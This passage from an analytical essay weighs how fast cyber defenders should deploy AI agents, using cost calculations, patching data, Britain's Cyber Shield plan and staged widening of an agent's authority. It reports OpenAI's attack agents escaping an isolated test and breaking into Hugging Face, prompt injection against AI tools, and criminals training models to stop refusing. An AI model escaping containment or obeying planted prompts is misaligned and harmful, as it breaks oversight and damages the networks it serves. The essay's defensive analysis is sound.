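Keeping flaws secret is a poor alternative to fixing them. Some people want the British government to stop publishing its code now that AI can search it quickly. Infobae's *Un investigador usó IA de Anthropic para hallar más de 100 fallas* (2026) reports that Nesbitt-Smith replied that closing the code without first fixing the flaws would be the worst outcome. Attackers probably have copies already, and closing the code would draw their attention to the weak points.

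### Giving defenders better models first

Defenders would gain time if they could search for flaws with a better model than attackers have. Guo and colleagues recommended early access for defenders in 2025, and AI companies have since tried it. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview for defence. According to Assured (2026), the model could find and exploit unknown flaws by itself and had already found thousands of serious ones. OpenAI also reserves some of its models' cyber abilities for approved defenders.

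The value of such a lead depends on how quickly the fixes reach users. If attackers can run an open model about as good as the restricted one after seven months, defenders have roughly 210 days. SecurityInfoWatch's *Veracode finds public sector application risk is increasing with government security debt* (2025) reports the security company Veracode's finding that organisations took an average of 252 days to fix half the flaws in their software, and public bodies took 315. At that pace, more than half the flaws would still be unfixed when attackers caught up. Organisations that fix the most dangerous flaws first would do better than the averages suggest.

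Defenders also can't be sure of keeping this access. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using the newest models. AISI had resumed its tests by October, but a defender whose procedures rely on a restricted model needs a plan for losing access to it.

### Whether defenders should train their own attack agents

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that defenders should go further and build their own attack agents. They focus on indiscriminate criminals, who can tolerate many failures and can train open models to stop refusing requests. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that if nobody can keep attack agents away from these criminals, defenders need equally good agents to predict what the criminals will do.

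Three proposals are meant to help defenders find and fix flaws before an attack. The first is a set of tests that covers every stage of an attack. The second is to train agents through practice, since most attack agents still follow procedures that people wrote and don't learn from experience. Practice suits this work because an exploit either succeeds or fails. The third is to confine these agents to closely monitored copies of real systems and use what they discover to train separate agents that only detect and repair flaws.

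Unlike a simple list of flaws, an attack agent can show which flaws an attacker could combine to reach something valuable.

The main danger is that attackers could steal the agent or copy the methods used to train it. Guo and colleagues list many defensive tools that would also help attackers, including tools that find flaws, explain their causes or write fixes. Wenbo Guo is an author of both papers, so he evidently considers the risk manageable. Zhuo and colleagues concede that it would be hard to ensure that only responsible people use expert-level agents. They doubt that training a model to behave safely would be enough, and suggest strict controls on who can use it.

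They wrote in February 2026, five months before OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test and broke into Hugging Face. That incident weakens their third proposal, because OpenAI has far more money and expertise than most defenders and still failed to contain its own attack agents. A hospital or a small software firm would probably be worse at containing them.

The argument makes a stronger case for giving defenders access to attack agents than for having them train and own the agents. A large software maker might benefit from an agent that knows its products well. Most other organisations could hire a specialist firm to run the tests, and would then have no dangerous agent to guard.

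### Organisations with old software and few staff

Finding flaws faster helps only if somebody can fix them. If a team finds 50 flaws a month and has time to fix ten, it will still fix only ten if an agent finds 500. The agent's reports may slow the team down, because someone has to read them.

Public bodies differ widely in how fast they fix software flaws. According to SecurityInfoWatch, Veracode found that the best fixed more than 9% of their flaws each month, while the worst fixed 0.1%. A third of the flaws in government applications were still there after two years, and 15% lasted more than five. Veracode sells tools for finding and fixing flaws, so it has an interest in describing the problem as serious.

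More staff wouldn't solve all of this. In Veracode's data, code from outside suppliers and open-source projects accounted for 70% of the critical flaws that public bodies had left open for more than a year. Such flaws also took about 50% longer to fix than flaws in the organisations' own code. If a hospital scanner runs on software whose maker has gone out of business, nobody may be able to write a fix. The hospital can then only isolate the scanner from the network or replace it, and using an AI agent to find ten more flaws wouldn't change those options or the budget. Infobae reports that budget cuts had already led several British departments to neglect maintaining their systems.

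AI can help these organisations more by ranking the flaws they already know about. Suppose 20 of an organisation's 1,000 known flaws would let an attacker reach something important, and the team can fix ten flaws a month. After two months, a team that chooses at random will probably have fixed none of the 20, while a team with a perfect ranking will have fixed them all. But if the agent wrongly puts five of the 20 at the bottom of the list, those five could stay open for years, so the team needs to know how often the agent makes this mistake.

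Small organisations also benefit from faster discovery of flaws when somebody else installs the fixes. If a firm uses online services for email and accounting, the suppliers can repair a flaw for every customer on the same day. The firm doesn't need to hire anyone to install the fixes, but it depends on the suppliers to test each one properly.

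## How fast should defenders deploy AI?

Defenders need AI agents to be reliable, which is a reason to deploy them slowly. But testing an agent takes time, and intruders keep attacking in the meantime, so how slowly defenders should go depends on what they lose while they wait.

### The price of waiting

This example uses invented figures. A company suffers 12 intrusions a year, each costing $2 million unless someone stops it. Its analysts stop 40% of them. An agent that contains threats automatically would respond sooner and stop 85%. That would prevent an extra 45% of the $24 million in potential losses, saving $10.8 million a year. But the agent would also make 600 wrong containments a year, and their cost depends on what it disconnects.

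| What each wrong containment disconnects | Cost of each | Cost of 600 | Net result of acting automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laptop | $5,000 | $3 million | Gain of $7.8 million |
| A server | $100,000 | $60 million | Loss of $49.2 million |

The agent breaks even when a wrong containment costs $18,000 on average. The company should automate the isolation of laptops soon but wait to automate the disconnection of servers, because each month of delay costs it $650,000 for laptops and saves it $4.1 million for servers.

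A company that gives its agent one setting for everything could miss this. Suppose laptops account for two-thirds of the $10.8 million and 500 of the 600 mistakes, and servers account for the rest. Automating both would lose $1.7 million a year, but automating only the laptops would gain $4.7 million.

The right amount of testing differs too. For laptops, starting at once and watching the agent closely is a cheaper test than a long trial. Testing for another three months before letting the agent isolate laptops would forgo about $2 million in savings. If the company starts at once and the agent makes ten times as many mistakes as expected, it will wrongly isolate about 115 laptops in the first week instead of 12. Somebody will notice the mistakes, and that week will have cost about $370,000 more than it saved.

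The company can't check the 85% figure so quickly, because it has only about three intrusions a quarter. Even an agent that does stop 85% has a 39% chance of missing at least one of three. But the company only needs to know that the agent stops more than 52.5% of intrusions, because isolating laptops is worthwhile above that rate. Stopping 15 of 20 staged intrusions would show this with 95% confidence, if the staged intrusions resemble real ones.

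### How fast intruders move

Automatic response is most useful when defenders have little time. CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, the period between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. The average for criminal intrusions was 29 minutes in 2025, 65% faster than in 2024, and the fastest took 27 seconds. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) describes a case in which data theft began within four minutes of the break-in.

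Mandiant, Google's incident response business, reports an even shorter time. Some criminals break in and then hand their access to another group, which does the main damage. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so the hand-off needs no negotiation. The second group may not start work within 22 seconds, though. Such hand-offs occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

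Other intruders are in no hurry. Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026) summarises Mandiant's figures for dwell time, the time an intruder spends in a network before being discovered. The median rose from 11 days to 14, and in espionage cases it can reach four months. Google Cloud attributes the rise to spies and insiders who value long, undetected access. Against such intruders, better detection matters more than faster containment, because a defender loses little by spending ten minutes on approval when a spy has already been in the network for ten weeks.

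MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), by the researcher who stopped WannaCry in 2017, points out that the organisation must get from the first alert to containment within those 29 minutes. In many organisations, the analysts can't order repairs themselves and have to wait while other departments discuss what to do, which can take days. If containment takes 30 minutes after someone confirms the alert, the organisation will be too late to stop the average intruder even if an agent confirms the alert instantly.

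### Calls to match the attackers' speed

Some officials and security companies want defenders to let AI act because attackers already do. In the Cabinet Office's *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government*, the British security minister, Dan Jarvis, calls for systems that find and address weaknesses "at a speed and scale no human can match". Nikesh Arora, head of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells defensive AI, says in The Straits Times' *The war between businesses and hackers enters a perilous new era* that "AI has to fight AI". Rik Ferguson of Forescout also expects human-speed operations to struggle, Professional Security reports, but he wants safeguards on any automatic response.

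The NCSC's Cyber Shield is the most ambitious plan of this kind. It pairs "red" agents, which look for weaknesses, with "blue" agents, which defend against threats in real time. The organisations that own the networks would control the agents. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026) describes six functions:

- reliable, explainable agents that can safely change live systems
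- secure cooperation between agents that belong to different owners
- automated discovery and repair of weaknesses
- shared information about threats
- scans of important British internet addresses
- rapid national measures, such as blocking a malicious domain everywhere

The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that some form of national scanning already exists, but fully autonomous repair does not. When the NCSC published the Cyber Shield plan in July 2026, it promised to "test, iterate, scale" but gave no timeline. *NCSC Annual Review*, from the technology trade body techUK, has since described a five-year programme in which the NCSC supplies the platform and data, and industry builds the defensive tools. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the first phase has £60 million, including a £25 million fund for British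 companies and researchers.

ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* describes agents that first identify weaknesses and threats, then make repairs, and only later detect and contain intruders. This order is more cautious than the talk of machine speed suggests, and practitioners doubt that even this work will go quickly. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio told Computer Weekly that old equipment and slow patching will keep most important organisations well below machine speed. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse, who runs penetration tests, finds weak passwords and poor settings more often than flaws an AI agent would flag.

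### Fast responses that need no AI

MalwareTech accepts that defenders must act faster but denies that they need AI to do it. Attackers were already automating their work in 2003, when the malware SQL Slammer doubled its number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds. The breakout times CrowdStrike reports were also falling before ChatGPT appeared, so AI can't be the whole cause of the decline.

Some alerts are almost never false, such as the one for a program that copies stored passwords out of a computer's memory. Nearly every product that monitors computers can use a fixed rule to isolate a machine automatically after such an alert. MalwareTech argues that a team can reconnect a laptop later, but "you can't un-ransom a network". A Windows feature called Credential Guard is better still, because it keeps the passwords where the intruder can't reach them.

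Ordinary automation reduces the cost of waiting for AI. Suppose that fixed rules would stop 70% of the company's intrusions and wrongly isolate only 50 laptops a year. The company would gain $6.95 million compared with relying on its analysts alone. Adding the AI agent would raise the share of intrusions stopped to 85% and the number of wrong isolations to 600, for a further gain of $850,000. The rules would provide nearly 90% of the combined benefit, so each month of delay with the agent would cost about $71,000, compared with $650,000 if the company had no rules. A fair estimate of what AI adds should therefore use good ordinary automation as its baseline.

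Fixed rules do less against an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and sets off no such alert. MalwareTech's claim in September that AI-automated attacks were still extremely rare now looks outdated, given the ARTEX campaigns and the increase the NCSC has reported since. According to CrowdStrike, as reported by ITPro, a China-linked group called Vapor Panda used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in 11 days. But the case for fixed rules doesn't depend on AI attacks being rare.

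### Widening an agent's authority in steps

Official guidance tells defenders to start with low-risk tasks but leaves them to decide when to go further. They could widen the agent's authority as evidence accumulates, which fits both Zeltser's levels of autonomy and the NCSC's "test, iterate, scale". The table sketches how the company in the example might do this, using illustrative limits.

| What the agent may do | Evidence that justifies it | What should reverse it |
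|---|---|---|
| Summarise and rank alerts | It reports the attack in replays of recorded intrusions, including some with planted text | It hides or plays down a staged attack |
| Propose containment for a person to approve | It recognises at least 15 of 20 staged intrusions | It falls below that in a later set |
| Isolate ordinary laptops alone | Its wrong proposals would have cost less than the delay, and staff have practised reconnecting laptops | More than 25 wrong isolations in a week, or any isolation of a protected machine |
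| Disable shared accounts for 20 minutes | The company knows which programs use each account, and the agent has kept within its limits on laptops | A block stops a program that nobody had listed |
| Disconnect servers alone | Wrong proposals are rare, and a tested backup limits the cost of each mistake | A mistake costs more than the backup should have allowed |

The limit of 25 wrong isolations a week comes from the first calculation. The agent should average about 12 a week, and it stops paying for itself at about 41. If its mistakes are independent and it still makes 600 a year, the chance that it exceeds 25 in at least one week of the year is only about 1%. Exceeding the limit therefore probably means that something has changed, and the company finds out before the agent starts to cost more than it saves.

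The company could benefit from automatically disconnecting servers if wrong disconnections fell from 600 a year to below 108. Ten days without the AI proposing a wrong disconnection would show with 95% confidence that the rate was that low. At 600 a year, about 16 would normally occur in that time. But ten days without an error would not show whether the AI could make a rare mistake that costs $10 million. A backup that takes over from a disconnected server protects the company even from mistakes it has never seen.

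Setting the limits in advance also makes managers less likely to abandon the agent after one bad mistake. Under a written rule, the agent can return to the previous step, where a person approves its proposals, until the team understands the fault. A new version of the model should also go back a step until it passes the same tests.

An emergency may justify disconnecting a server, which the agent couldn't normally do alone. ITPro reports that Sam Thornton of the security company Bridewell advises organisations to rehearse such decisions with the people who run their operations, and to agree beforehand who can authorise containment that interrupts a service. This shortens the wait for approval without giving the agent any new power.

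### The agent as a target

Every new permission also makes the agent more valuable to an intruder. CrowdStrike says attackers injected malicious prompts into generative AI tools at more than 90 organisations. The figure isn't limited to security agents, so it shows that attackers use the method but not how well it would work against a defender's agent.

The damage an intruder could do by taking control of the agent depends on the agent's permissions. If the agent can isolate at most 20 laptops a day, the intruder can cost the company $100,000 a day in lost work until someone steps in. If the agent can also reset passwords and install software everywhere, the intruder could take over the whole network. If a takeover would cost $50 million, a 16% chance of one each year would cancel the $7.8 million gain from automatic isolation. The extra permissions would add nothing to that gain, because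 isolating a laptop doesn't require them.

Defenders who deploy an AI agent in a hurry are more likely to give it too much access, because using an administrator's account is the quickest way to get it working. It takes longer to list the few permissions the agent needs and to test what happens when it reads text planted by an attacker.

Sharing information between agents creates another danger. If an attacker gets one organisation's agent to report a supplier's website as malicious, a national system that accepts the report could block the supplier everywhere within minutes. The Cyber Shield plan calls for securing how its agents cooperate. Applying a new block to a few organisations first, as CrowdStrike now does with its updates, would also help, although if the site really were malicious, attackers would have longer to use it against the others.

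### How many defenders use agents

A survey by the threat intelligence company Flashpoint, published on 13 October 2026, suggests that most defenders are still cautious. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 25% of security teams used AI agents in defence and 20% were running closed pilots. Another 35% were considering adopting them over the next one to two years, and 20% had no plans to try them.

The share that lets agents act, for example by blocking internet addresses, is probably smaller than 25%, because that figure also includes uses such as finding information and ranking alerts. Simpler uses of AI are much more common. MalwareTech knows of no company running security operations for others that doesn't use generative AI in some way.

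The reasons for caution partly match the argument from reliability. Respondents worried about wrong decisions, whether they could audit an agent's work and how much control to give it. "An agent that's confidently wrong is worse than one that's slow," one said. But they also mentioned cost, regulation and data leaks, which could slow adoption even if agents never made a mistake. Flashpoint sells to these teams. The survey also has no matching figure for attackers, so it can't show which side adopts agents faster.

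### Whether the gap shows in attack data

In September 2026, Martin noted that no rise in attacks had appeared to match the record rate of software fixes. One might expect such a rise by now if AI helps attackers first. The NCSC's annual review, published on 3 November, covers the year to 31 August. ITPro reports that the agency received 1,831 reports of attacks in that period and gave support in 337 cases, of which 80 were nationally significant. Infosecurity Magazine reported 204 nationally significant incidents for the year before.

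A 61% fall is hard to reconcile with a surge in successful attacks. But the 204 was 130% higher than the previous year's figure, which must have been about 89, so the latest number may be a return to normal after an exceptional year. The count also ended only a few weeks after ARTEX became available, and just before September, when the NCSC says AI-assisted attacks began to increase significantly.

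Surveys of victims show mixed trends. Computer Weekly's *Almost half of UK businesses hit by cyber attacks* reports that 43% of British businesses suffered a breach or attack in 2025–26, about the same as the year before. The share hit by ransomware, which encrypts or steals data for ransom, fell from 3% to 1%, but the share that lost revenue or share value because of an attack rose from 2% to 5%. In December, the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* said that significant cases may go unreported, and announced plans to make medium and large businesses report them.

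CrowdStrike found that AI-enabled attacks rose 89% in 2025, but this doesn't show that attacks as a whole increased. If a gang that already attacked 50 companies a year starts using AI in those attacks, the number of AI-enabled attacks rises by 50 while the total stays the same. The NCSC has not seen AI make a new class of attack possible in real attacks, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026).

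Attack counts are a poor test of the predicted gap between attackers and defenders. Attackers could adopt AI well before defenders and use it to do the same work with fewer people, leaving the total unchanged. A rise could also have other causes. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, sees "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, but he blames weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long. Such a rise would fit both the argument from reliability and the simpler explanation that organisations had not installed the fixes.

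A better test would compare organisations that let AI agents act with similar ones that don't, and count both the intrusions each group stops and the services it breaks. So far, the British data neither confirm the gap nor rule it out.

### Shortening the delay

Defenders could also get reliable agents sooner, without lowering their standards, by sharing evaluations. Each defender would then have less need to find out for itself beforehand whether the AI works. An organisation with five intrusions a year needs 600 years to collect 3,000 of them, but 600 such organisations could do it in one year. They would have to trust one another with sensitive records, and Pete Luban of the security company AttackIQ told Infosecurity Magazine that this trust would be the biggest challenge for Cyber Shield. Each organisation would still need to test the agent on its own network, but mainly for false alarms,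 which are quick to collect.

Pooling reports of mistakes would help defenders learn about rare disasters that one defender may never see in a trial. The British government is considering how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, criticises the plan in ITPro because it has no timetable and might cover only the operators of essential services, not AI companies. For a defender choosing an agent, reports from operators may be more useful than those from AI companies, because they would show what went wrong on live networks.

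Earlier access to new models gives defenders a head start, though they still need evaluation, control and predictability more than attackers do. If a defender needs six months to test an agent and gets the model six months before attackers do, it can deploy the agent as soon as attackers get the model. The head start may be much shorter, though. The Straits Times notes that soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI produced models that AISI thought might be even stronger. Early access also does little for an organisation with nobody to run the tests. techUK reports that the NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from defensive AI while others fall behind.

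Proof that an action is safe would weaken the premise that mistakes harm defenders more than attackers, and part of the premise that defenders need predictable behaviour. Suppose a program could prove that half of all proposed server disconnections would interrupt nobody's work, and blocked the rest. If the proven half accounts for half of the $10.8 million gain, the company would save $5.4 million a year with no costly mistakes, instead of losing $49.2 million. The agent could be as erratic as before, because only actions proven safe would go through. Researchers can't yet supply such proofs for most real networks.

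Defenders must answer for what an agent does, and clearer liability rules would make that easier. Managers may delay approving an agent because they don't know who would pay for its mistakes. The British government plans to consult in 2027 on who should bear liability for cyber breaches, techUK reports. The result could speed up deployment or slow it down. If each intrusion costs the company $2 million and its customers another $3 million, making the company pay for both would raise the value of the agent's extra successes from $10.8 million to $27 million. The company could then accept wrong containments costing up to $45,000 each, instead of $18,000. Heavier liability for the agent's own mistakes would make the company less willing to deploy it.

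Governments can also make attackers need more reliable AI by reducing what they earn from successful attacks. Britain plans to ban ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. If the ban cut the reward in the earlier example from $100,000 to $20,000, attempts at $168 each would need to succeed about 0.8% of the time to break even, up from 0.17%. An attacker could still profit from an agent that failed 99% of the time.
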